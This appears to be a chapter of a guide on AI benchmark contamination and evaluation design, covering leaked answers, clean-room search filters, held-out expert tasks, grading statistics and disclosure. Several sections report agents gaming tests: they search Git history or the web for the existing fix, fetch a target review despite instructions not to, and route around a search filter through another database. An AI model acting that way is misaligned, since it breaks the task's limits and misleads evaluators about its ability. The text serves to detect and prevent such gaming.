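Once a benchmark is public, copies of its tasks can end up in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) could check this for Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They found that the data contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

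Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for signs of leaked answers in what a model writes. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software in that task, had added `edit_only` around version 4.1.

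OpenAI then built an automated probe. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference solution and tests. It then questioned another model over 15 turns, varying its approach. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the reply contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions. All three models tested (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the solution or exact details of the description for some tasks.

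The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest a leak. Gemini received only a task's ID and replied with the bug description, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change, which is hard to explain unless it had already seen the fix. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which nearly states the fix. But its answer also checked for a missing password, as the real fix does, and this is better evidence of a leak.

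Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy package Astropy word for word. The fix for the benchmark task deleted that comment, so it must already have been in Astropy's code, and Claude could have learned it without seeing the benchmark or the fix. A new task may therefore not be a fresh test if its source material is old. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) raises this problem for benchmarks that ask agents to reproduce published research, since the papers are very likely in the training data.

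### Why recall does not measure inflation

OpenAI's probe shows that the three models had seen some of the material, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores. The questioner knew the solution and had 15 turns to get the model to reproduce it, whereas an agent in a normal run gets no such help. A model may also recall a fix that it could have worked out anyway. OpenAI published examples of recall but did not report how many tasks were affected.

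The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 passed all of them through recall, they would account for about six percentage points of its score. The effect could be smaller, since some passes may have been good guesses, or larger, since recall may have helped on ordinary tasks. OpenAI reports that exposed models were more likely to succeed because they had details that the faulty tests required and the task descriptions omitted.

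To measure how much leaked answers inflate scores, researchers need either the same model with and without exposure to the answers or a new set of equally hard tasks. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites GSM1k, a faithful re-creation of an older maths benchmark, where accuracy fell by up to 8%. Building an equally hard second version of an agent benchmark would take much more work.

### Weaker signs in SWE-Bench Pro

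OpenAI also ran its probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution word for word. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen by 57 points in eight months. This is weak evidence of leakage, because models also improved quickly over the period.

There is better evidence that agents found answers during runs. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents agents that searched a project's history for the existing fix or looked for the corrected code online. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis removed its SWE-Bench Pro tasks in June 2026, according to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm did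 so because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The change also reordered the firm's ranking. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Copying might explain part of this shift, but the replacement benchmark also has different tasks, so nobody can tell how much.

### Answers in a project's history

Programmers use Git to record every change to a project. A mined programming task gives the agent the project as it stood just before a fix. If the benchmark's makers copy the whole record, the copy also contains the fix.

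*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such case in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web content. Before editing anything, the agent searched the history for the issue number and opened the change it found. The paper's standard setup prevents this by deleting the history and starting a new one that contains only the faulty version. It also warns that web search leads to the same fix, so blocking only the history or only web search isn't enough.

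*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured how much this leak affects scores. It found that 300 tasks in various programming languages still had their fixes in the history, and that agents could find the fixes using numbers in the task descriptions. It then compared the scores of eight models before and after removing the later changes from the history. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped by 8 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2, and no model scored higher afterwards.

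Each model had only one run per condition, so a two-point drop in any one model could easily be chance. But if the clean-up had no effect and there were no ties, all eight models would score lower about once in 256 times. The leak probably raised scores, and by different amounts for different models, so it could also change their ranking.

Looking at the history isn't always cheating, because programmers often read old changes to understand a project. *FrogNano* (2026) sets out rules for distinguishing ordinary reading from cheating. The most reliable sign of a leak is that the agent opened a change dated after the starting version. Matching issue numbers are less reliable. For example, Django's task IDs use GitHub's numbers, while its change descriptions use numbers from a separate ticket system.

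Answers can also leak through the benchmark's own files. An audit of *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests memory across several coding sessions, found that agents could read files outside their working folder, including the hidden answers. *DreamBench-SWE* then moved the agents into containers without those files and found no evidence that they had read hidden answers there, though they still had network access.

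### Answers found on the web

Agents that search the web can find a benchmark's answers even if their models never saw them in training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this on six sets of medical questions. It distinguishes search results that only point to a benchmark or exam site, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

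On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi Deep Research opened a page containing the answer for about 24% of questions and got about 95% of those right. Web search raised its overall score from 72.5% to 87.3%. It still scored about 85% on questions with no detected leak, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

The paper's headline figure is score inflation of up to four points on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-written test. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those with no leak of any kind (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, and those answers could add at most two points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. On MedMCQA, the same subtraction would give negative inflation.

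An agent can visit many pages with leaked answers without scoring much higher. Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

A narrower search tool doesn't always prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search restricted sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same MedQA questions. But its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, which takes its questions from PubMed articles.

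### SciConBench's clean room

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested agents with access to the answers blocked. Their benchmark, SciConBench, uses Cochrane reviews, in which experts combine the available studies on a medical question, such as whether cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia helps people with cancer. The agent must find the evidence and write its own conclusion, which a model then compares with the experts' conclusion.

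The score combines accuracy and coverage. If an agent states ten facts, and the review supports six and contradicts one, its precision is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54. If it also covers half the facts in the experts' conclusion, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 2 × 0.54 × 0.5/(0.54 + 0.5), or about 0.52.

Jung and colleagues call their restricted setup a clean room. Its search tools remove results from Cochrane's own sites, results whose titles match a Cochrane review or contain the word "Cochrane", and anything published after the target review. The browsing tool also blocks pages that contain "Cochrane" or the review's title. In a manual check of 150 tool outputs, the filter removed every copy of the target review and caught about 97% of leaks. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage of a review.

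The main test used 268 reviews published after the training cutoff of every model in it. These are the F1 scores of the seven systems that answered all 268 questions:

| System | No tools | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
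| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

Every system did worse in the clean room, and their ranking changed. Sonar Reasoning Pro fell from third to fifth, and GPT-5.1 rose from fifth to third. Comparing these systems on the open web would therefore partly measure how well they find an existing review.

Jung and colleagues attribute much of the open-web performance to such lookups, and they saw agents retrieve the target review even when told not to. But the drop may overstate the effect, because the filter also removes legitimate evidence. For example, a useful medical article might contain the word "Cochrane" because it cites a different review. GPT-5.1 also scored lower in the clean room than with no tools at all, so something besides access to the answers affects these scores.

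Whether looking up an answer counts as cheating depends on what the score is used to claim. A doctor who asks about insomnia would be glad if the agent found the Cochrane review, so a score from a test with open web access is relevant to that use. It is a poor guide to how well the agent would answer questions that nobody has reviewed yet.

Agents can also get around a filter. Jung and colleagues later tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which recalled a review's identification number and used it to fetch the article from another database. They have since blocked that route. Newer models have made some progress within the restrictions, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411.

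### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it prevents | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Copying from public files | Outsiders cannot check the tasks | Tasks sent to model providers |
| Canary strings | Accidental training on the original file | Very little | Copies without the marker |
| Monthly additions | Training on material that did not yet exist | Constant upkeep and small batches | Answers on the live web |
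| Fresh synthetic instances | Recall of particular answers | Generating and checking new tasks | The pattern behind the tasks |
| Blocked search and history | Lookup during the run | Special tools and lost evidence | Recall from training |
| Review of each run | Credit for answers that the agent looked up | A judge for every passing run | Leaks the judge misses |

A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. OpenAI recommends canaries along with password protection. Canaries work only if developers apply the filter, and a forum post that repeats an exam question won't contain the string. An agent can also find a leaked file by searching for its canary, so Artificial Analysis counts a search for a task's canary as evidence of cheating.

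Adding new reviews each month works well against training leaks but produces little data. The SciConBench dashboard tests models on a fixed core set and on rolling panels of newly published reviews. The 268 reviews in the main test appeared over about 11 months, or roughly 24 a month. With 24 reviews, the standard error of o3-deep-research's clean-room score would be nearly 0.04, while its lead over o4-mini-deep-research was only 0.022. Waiting to combine several panels would make the comparison more reliable, but by then the oldest reviews might be in a new model's training data.

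Blocking is also difficult. CAIS blocked GitHub's web addresses and moved each project's history to a hidden folder, but it warns that stronger models may find other ways to game the test. Deleting the history would be safer, since an agent that searched the whole disk might find the hidden folder. Clean rooms work only with agents that accept the evaluator's search tools, so Jung and colleagues had to leave out Gemini Deep Research and Grok Deep Research.

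Artificial Analysis gives agents internet access and checks the runs afterwards. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a judge agent reads the full record of every passing run and scores it zero if the tested agent obtained the solution from outside. Agents may read documentation, and searching for the solution isn't penalized if the search finds nothing. This keeps the test closer to normal work than blocking internet access would, but it depends on an accurate judge and a complete record. It is also poorly suited to catching a solution that the model remembers from training.

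### Are regenerated tasks free of contamination?

A generator can replace every name and number in a task, so that a memorised answer no longer helps. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether this protects a benchmark. They trained Olmo 3 on regenerated versions of half of the 250 problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, both on the originals of those problems and on the other half, which it had never seen in any form.

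Training on exact copies helped by about the same amount, which suggests that the model learned how MuSR problems work more than it memorised answers. Its score on a related test of detective stories stayed at about 28%. That is weak evidence that the improvement was narrow, because the score was already close to random guessing before the training.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, in which the researchers mixed 500 regenerated problems into 10,000 training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR problems than the same models trained without the regenerated problems. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the uncontaminated version's score fell.

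The effect also depends on the benchmark. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, equivalent problems raised accuracy by seven points on the unseen half and by almost 12 points on a separate programming test. These gains look more like a broader improvement in programming than a trick that only works on MBPP.

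These were small models answering text questions, so the size of the effect on agents is unknown. The risk is clearest when one pipeline produces both the training tasks and the test. In the invoice example, a model trained on 10,000 generated spreadsheets could learn that the due date is always in column D, and testing it on new invoices from the same generator would not reveal that it relies on this pattern.

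Ordinary filters mostly look for matching text, so they won't remove training examples that are equivalent to a test problem but worded differently. Spiesberger and colleagues found an equivalent of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data, and of 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. The best published filter they tried removed only 6.5% of the equivalents it was tested on.

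### Are private expert tasks safe?

Expert-written tasks can still be public. Experts wrote SciConBench's answers, but anyone can find them online. OpenAI has also released some of GDPval's privately written tasks.

If a model runs on a company's servers, evaluators have to send that company even their unpublished tasks. During the run, the company receives the instruction, the files that the agent reads and, if the agent succeeds, a correct solution. Grading with a model may also expose the scoring criteria to a second company. Contracts can forbid providers to train on this material, but an outside evaluator has little means of checking whether they comply.

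*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of ARC-AGI-2 handle the risk of leaked answers. In this benchmark of human-written puzzles, a model works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Commercial models attempt a semi-private set of 120 puzzles, which could leak, while another 120 stay fully private for a competition's final scoring.

Keeping test puzzles secret doesn't stop a model from training on similar public ones. The prompt gave Gemini 3 Deep Think each grid as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor its colours, but the model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. This shows that Gemini had learned from public ARC material, not that it had seen the private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues think such knowledge helps on private puzzles that closely resemble the public ones, but they don't know how much.

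Private tasks are also harder to audit. Outsiders could count the faulty tests in SWE-bench because they could read them. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use*, ARC Prize publishes detailed results for the 25 public environments in ARC-AGI-3 but only overall scores for the other 110. Outsiders can therefore inspect only the public environments, and ARC Prize warns that scores on those aren't a valid measure of progress because developers can tune their systems to them.

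## How should the two benchmarks be combined to support a claim?

A team can develop its agent on synthetic tasks and support its claim with expert-written tasks that it keeps hidden until the agent is finished. It should run the same simple baseline on both sets and report the agent's gain over that baseline separately for each, because a large, precise gain on synthetic tasks can't make up for an uncertain one on the work that the claim is about.

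### From a claim to two sets of tasks

The team should write the claim before it makes any tasks. Suppose a software company wants to say that its invoice agent prepares overdue-debt schedules for mid-sized firms better than the same model in a one-tool loop, at no more than $2 per schedule. The task authors then need to use files from mid-sized firms, and "better" has to be judged by a grader that a credit controller would accept. The $2 limit rules out an agent that wins by making 20 attempts. The company also has to decide the smallest gain worth having, say five percentage points.

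Credit controllers then list the abilities the job needs, such as finding each customer's payment terms and matching part-payments to the right invoices. They estimate how often each ability is needed and write perhaps ten example tasks with answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes AutoBenchmark, in which an agent builds the tasks but a person can specify what to measure, how to measure it, or both, in as little as one sentence. One sentence would be too little here, because the agent would have to guess how often customers have special payment terms.

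The generator turns the controllers' list and model tasks into a development set of, say, 1,000 tasks. A low score on that set may only mean that the tasks or the grader are broken. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive check used at Meta on benchmarks built from the company's own code changes. An agent runs models of known relative strength on each candidate benchmark and repairs the benchmark if the results look wrong. A deliberately trivial benchmark and five broken graders all failed the check. When the researchers shuffled the models' labels to remove any true order, at most 1.4% of simulated benchmarks passed. They rightly call the check necessary but not sufficient, since a set of invoices that tested only addition might also put stronger models first.

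A different group of controllers writes the held-out tasks from their own files. They see the claim and the list of abilities, but not the model tasks or anything the generator produced, so they may include kinds of work that the first group forgot. The grader's independence matters too. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers on language-model evaluation and found that scoring by models is becoming more common. Wang asks whether tests that models help to write, take and grade add independent evidence or repeat the models' blind spots. If one model writes the invoice tasks and grades them, it may misread the same payment terms both times.

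If the invoice project adjusted its generator until the generated tasks ranked agents in the same order as the held-out set, that set would no longer be an independent test. A team that wants to calibrate its generator should pay for some extra expert tasks and treat them as part of the development set. *EvalBuilder* (2026) deliberately matches the rankings of an existing benchmark, which could produce a cheap substitute for it. It gives a model 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks that rank a group of agents as the benchmark does, and lets the model read the existing scores and records of runs.

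### Opening the held-out set

Before anyone sees a held-out result, the team writes down which version of the agent it will test, how many runs it will make, which measure counts and how it will treat crashes. The treatment of crashes can matter a great deal. In Starace's comparison of harnesses, excluding the runs affected by a faulty web tool doubled the gap. Including or excluding such runs might be reasonable, but a team that decides after seeing both results will be inclined to choose whichever gives the better result.

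The baseline runs on both sets with the same model and the same limits on time and money as the agent being tested. The sets differ in difficulty, so comparing an 82% on one with a 41% on the other is not very informative. The gain over the baseline on each set compares two agents on identical tasks.

Once developers read the failed held-out runs and fix what they find, those tasks can no longer serve as a held-out test, and experts have to write new ones for the next test. Suppose the company can afford 240 expert tasks, and the agent and baseline get different results on 20% of them. Using all 240 in one test gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points for the agent's gain over the baseline. Splitting them into three batches of 80 lets the company test three releases, but raises the standard error to 5 points for each. For one important claim, the single large test is the better use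 of the money.

### A gain of 12 points and a gain of 2.5

Suppose the company goes with 80 tasks and gets these results from one run per task:

| | Synthetic tasks | Expert-written tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,000 | 80 |
| Baseline passed | 700 (70%) | 31 (39%) |
| Agent passed | 820 (82%) | 33 (41%) |
| Only the agent passed | 160 | 9 |
| Only the baseline passed | 40 | 7 |
| Gain | 12 points | 2.5 points |
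| Standard error | 1.4 points | 5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 9 to 15 points | −7 to 12 points |

The expert result is compatible with no gain and, barely, with the full 12-point gain on the synthetic tasks. The agent won four out of every five disagreements on the synthetic tasks. If that were also true of expert tasks, it would win nine or fewer of 16 disagreements only about 3% of the time. The gain on expert tasks is therefore probably smaller than 12 points, but the data don't establish this, because the difference between the two gains (9.5 points, with a standard error of 5.2) is less than two standard errors.

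The company can claim that its agent beats the baseline by 9 to 15 points on tasks from its own generator, provided it measured this on a fresh batch rather than on the tasks it used for tuning. It can also say that it found no reliable difference on 80 tasks written by credit controllers, where the agent could be anywhere from seven points worse to 12 points better. It cannot claim that the agent improves credit control by 12 points. A competitor cannot claim that the gain disappears on real work, because 80 tasks are too few to show that either.

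### Which data to buy next

Adding 3,000 more synthetic tasks would halve the synthetic benchmark's standard error, from 1.4 to 0.7 points, but the company would still not learn how well the agent handles credit controllers' files. The larger standard error, on the expert-written benchmark, is the one that matters for that.

Running the same 80 tasks more times is the cheapest way to reduce the standard error of the expert result. If half of the variance in that result comes from chance within runs, five runs per task would lower the standard error from 5 points to 3.9, and unlimited runs would lower it to 3.5. At $2 a run, four extra runs per task for both agents would cost at most $1,280. Reaching a standard error of 3.9 with single runs would take about 53 new tasks, or about 265 hours of expert work at five hours per task, as in *SpreadsheetBench 2*.

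After that, the company needs new expert tasks, and the number depends on the smallest gain it wants to detect. A study planned from the start to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gain needs about 150 tasks, 70 more than the company has. For a five-point gain it needs about 620, and the extra 540 would take roughly 2,700 hours. Rather than spend that time, the company may prefer to narrow its claim to the generated tasks, or to one part of the job that it can test more thoroughly.

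The company has already seen one result, so it can't keep adding tasks until the interval excludes zero. Testing at the 5% level after 80 tasks and again after 150 would raise the risk of a false alarm to about 8%. Using a 2.5% level both times keeps the total risk below 5%. A cleaner option is to run the final test only on new tasks, with their number fixed in advance.

### When the two sets agree or disagree

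| Synthetic tasks | Expert tasks | Possible explanations | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | The agent is better at the work | Report both, and take the size from the expert tasks |
| Gain | No gain | The team tuned to its tasks, or the generator leaves out something that matters | Test on a fresh synthetic batch |
| No gain | Gain | The synthetic tasks are too easy or lack the relevant ability; the expert tasks leaked; luck | Check for leaks, then repeat on new expert tasks |
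| No gain | No gain | The elaborate harness adds little for this work | Use the baseline |

"No gain" in this table means the interval rules out a gain large enough to matter. The invoice example doesn't fit any row yet, because its expert interval runs from −7 to 12 and a gain of five points would matter to the company. Showing that a gain is smaller than five points takes about as many tasks as detecting a five-point gain.

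The team can distinguish between the two explanations in the second row by testing the agent on a fresh batch of tasks from the same generator. If the 12-point gain falls to two points, the team had fitted its agent to particular tasks, as happened with the coding agents in *AgentSWE*. If the gain stays near 12, the agent is better at the kind of task the generator produces. To find out what is missing, the team should then sort the agent's failures on the expert-written tasks by the ability each task requires. For example, the agent may never read letters that give a customer extra time, and no synthetic task may contain such a letter.

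A gain on expert tasks alone is good news if it holds up. For example, if only the expert tasks include letters, a harness that is better at handling letters would show a gain only on those tasks. But without a synthetic gain, the evidence comes from a small set of tasks, so the team should check whether the agent found any answers online and how many versions of the harness they tried before this one.

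Faulty expert tasks can also hide a real gain. If a quarter of the tasks reject every answer, a 12-point gain on the working tasks becomes a nine-point gain on the whole set, because neither agent can pass the broken ones. The team should therefore audit the tasks before concluding that a gain failed to carry over.

### Why one average misleads

Combining all 1,080 tasks gives the agent a gain of 11.3 points with a standard error of 1.3. This result can hide a loss on the expert tasks, because over 90% of the tasks came from the generator. If the baseline had succeeded and the agent had failed on all 16 expert tasks where their results differed, the agent would have been 20 points worse at the work the customer pays for, but the combined gain would still have been 9.6 points.

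Giving the two sets equal weight doesn't solve the problem. The average gain becomes 7.25 points with a standard error of 2.6, which again looks reliable, even though there is no reliable gain on the expert tasks alone. Equal weighting also corresponds to a workload in which half the tasks are generated invoices, and no firm has that workload.

An average of several benchmarks can still be useful for a general ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, giving a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It publishes the weights, so a reader who cares only about coding can ignore the rest. But a company making a claim about one job has no reason to include other tasks in its score.

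### Correcting automatic grades with human ones

Expert tasks cost money to write and often again to grade. Prediction-powered inference reduces the grading cost. An automatic grader scores a large number of runs, people score a small random sample, and the disagreements in the sample show how much to correct the automatic average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

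θ̂ = (λ/*U*) Σ *g*(*W*ⱼ) + (1/*L*) Σ (*Z*ⱼ − λ*g*(*W*ⱼ))

The first sum covers *U* runs that have only an automatic grade, *g*(*W*). The second covers *L* runs that also have a human grade, *Z*. The number λ sets how much the automatic grades count. When λ is zero, the formula gives the plain average of the human grades.

Suppose the automatic grader passes 70% of 900 runs. On another 100 runs, it passes 72, while credit controllers pass 60. With λ = 1, the estimated pass rate is 0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.58. If the grader wrongly passed 14 of the 100 runs and wrongly failed two, the standard error is 4.1 points, compared with 4.9 using the controllers' grades alone. Controllers would have to grade 142 runs to reach the same precision without the grader. Lowering λ to about 0.66 would reduce the standard error to 3.8. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the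 grader is badly biased, because the bias affects both of the grader's pass rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The saving depends on how closely the grader matches human judgement. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If people and the grader each choose either side half the time, that level of agreement can narrow a confidence interval by only about 7%, even with unlimited automatic grades. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler method, using the automatic scores to organise the sample that people grade. For instance, a team might have people grade some runs from each of the high, middle and low score ranges. The team should add more elaborate corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full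 cost.

The bias cancels only if the automatic and human parts of the formula use runs from the same population of tasks, so the 1,000 synthetic tasks can't serve as the automatic part with the 80 expert tasks as the human part. Suppose the automatic grader finds a gain of 12 points on the synthetic tasks and 3.5 on the expert tasks, where human graders find 2.5. With λ = 1, the formula gives 12 + (2.5 − 3.5) = 11 points. This corrects the grader's one-point error but not the difference between generated and real invoices. The remaining bias is λ times the gap between the two automatic gains, here 8.5 points. Adding more synthetic tasks would make the estimate look more precise without reducing this bias.

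Two papers on these methods acknowledge the limit. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) lists representative sampling and a stable grader among its assumptions. The invoice company could meet these conditions if it had 1,000 real month-end files, ran the agent on all of them and asked controllers to grade a random 100. Prediction-powered inference would then reduce the amount of human grading needed, but somebody would still have to supply the files.

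### What a credible report discloses

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found two scores on SWE-bench Verified for nominally the same model, about ten points apart, and could not decide which to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official one had changed in the meantime. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scores 12 well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each describes the benchmark version, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 and the four older, non-agent papers 0.66. None of the eight reported what its runs had cost. One person did the scoring in a single pass, so the averages are rough, but it is hard to misjudge whether a paper gives a cost figure.

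Company announcements have the same weakness. In the published scores for models released in early September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranked first in agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubts that such a comparison means much, because companies disclosed little about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling behind each score.

For the invoice agent, a sufficient disclosure could fit on one page:

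| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task authors | Six credit controllers specified the abilities, a named model generated 1,000 tasks, and 13 other controllers wrote 80 |
| Harness | Exact versions, prompts, tools, retry rules and stopping rules for the agent and the baseline |
| Budget | At most $2 and 30 minutes per run, one run per task |
| Baseline | The same model with one tool and the same limits |
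| Uncertainty | Both gains with 95% intervals, allowing for tasks that share a template or an author |
| Access to held-out tasks | No developer saw them; the model's provider received them during the runs; this was the first time the set was opened |
| Funding | The company that sells the agent paid the authors, who were free to publish the result |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the label on a software environment can later refer to different contents, so they ask for a fingerprint computed from the contents themselves. Providers can also change the model behind a name without notice, so results should include the date of the runs. Readers also need to know the time limit, or they could mistake a slow agent for an incapable one. An audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 found that switching OpenAI models from the Codex harness to Terminus-2 cut accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but that the gap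 shrank when agents had more time.

The funding line is there because a funder may also choose the tasks, see them in advance or decide whether the results are published. A company can fund a sound test of its own product, but readers need to know which of these powers it had.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, want every score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes the running environment, tools, context handling, control loop, logging, checks on the agent's own work, and permissions. For comparing models, they accept either one disclosed harness for all of them or a grid that varies both model and harness, with at least two of each.

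Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each combination twice. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. They don't present that ratio as universal, and it depends heavily on the design, because they chose models with nearly equal leaderboard scores and harnesses that ranged from a bare loop to one with self-checking and error recovery. Dan and colleagues, who compared three established harnesses, found that the model mattered more than the harness.

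The grid also produced six changes of order out of nine possible comparisons, the most that three models and three harnesses allow. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that some harnesses suit some models better, but if the models were equally good, chance alone would give six almost half the time. The case for disclosing the harness still holds, because a reader who doesn't know the harness can't tell how much it mattered.

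The invoice company compared two harnesses on one model, which is half of the smallest grid. That comparison can support a claim about this agent, but to claim that the harness improves models in general, the company would have to repeat it with at least one more model.

### Private tests and outside scrutiny

Steunebrink (2026) argues in *How to Create a Benchmark* that domain experts should write or specify the tasks, that the tasks should have real business value and challenge the best current models, and that results should include diagnostic detail as well as an average. Steunebrink also recommends trials with human judges and control submissions to check the grading. The procedure described here is consistent with the advice on experts, who specify the development tasks and write the held-out ones. It fits less well with the demand for difficulty. A set of unusually hard months would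 help rank leading models, but a claim about ordinary overdue-debt schedules needs ordinary months too.

In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026) argue for openness on behalf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets. They argue that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on. They recommend that benchmark builders start from existing public tasks and tools, and put the effort saved into domain expertise and validation.

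Hugging Face's guide uses the example of a laboratory that wants an agent to analyse how graphene samples scatter light. The agent has to fit curves to the peaks in each measurement and calculate a ratio that indicates defects. Park (2026), in *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드*, a Korean summary of the guide, reports that a script which skipped the fitting and read off the heights of the peaks got the expected ratio in all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so the guide includes a check on the fitted values. The run records showed that 11 of the 13 failed runs by the model gpt-oss-120b had produced no results file and only two contained a bad fit, whereas the pass rate alone would have suggested that the model was poor at physics.

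Steunebrink is mainly concerned with who decides what the tasks contain, and Ghosh and colleagues with who can inspect them. A benchmark can satisfy both concerns by being expert-written and public. The two concerns conflict over the held-out set, because publishing it helps outsiders find faults but also lets the answers leak.

Evaluators have been keeping more of their tests private. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave held-out tests more weight in its index to prevent gaming, and added a private set of knowledge-work projects built by industry experts. By late October, 60% of the index came from tests with private test sets or withheld answers. Leaked answers are a good reason for this, but errors in private tests are harder to correct. According to a study cited in the Hugging Face guide, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one party. If that party's private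 test has a faulty grader, there is no second result that might reveal it. Zhu and colleagues showed that checking helps when they applied their checklist to CVE-Bench and reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest keeping the test questions private but publishing the harness, the scoring method and the reasons for the design. Those details would have been enough to expose the weak grader in the graphene example. But someone outside the team would still have to read the tasks themselves to find a mismatch between an instruction and its test, as in the ScienceAgentBench task whose instruction required chemical notation but whose test searched for ordinary drug names.

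An independent auditor could do that under a confidentiality agreement, but a small sample wouldn't be enough. If nine of the 80 expert tasks were faulty, an auditor who read a random 20 would miss all nine about 6% of the time, and would usually find too few to estimate how common the faults were. Reading all 80 is feasible and costs far less than writing them. The company can also publish each batch, along with the run records, once it is no longer used for testing. Outsiders could then check past claims and judge how far to trust the next batch from the same authors. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows why such records are useful. It released all its logs and, by searching them with a model, found agents that looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

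Neither step stops held-out tasks from reaching the company that runs the model. Google DeepMind has piloted a technical remedy, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The test takes place in a cryptographically secure environment that hides the tasks from the model's owner and the model's weights from the evaluator. This could let outsiders test a commercial model without revealing their tasks, but they would still need the auditor to check whether the tasks are any good.
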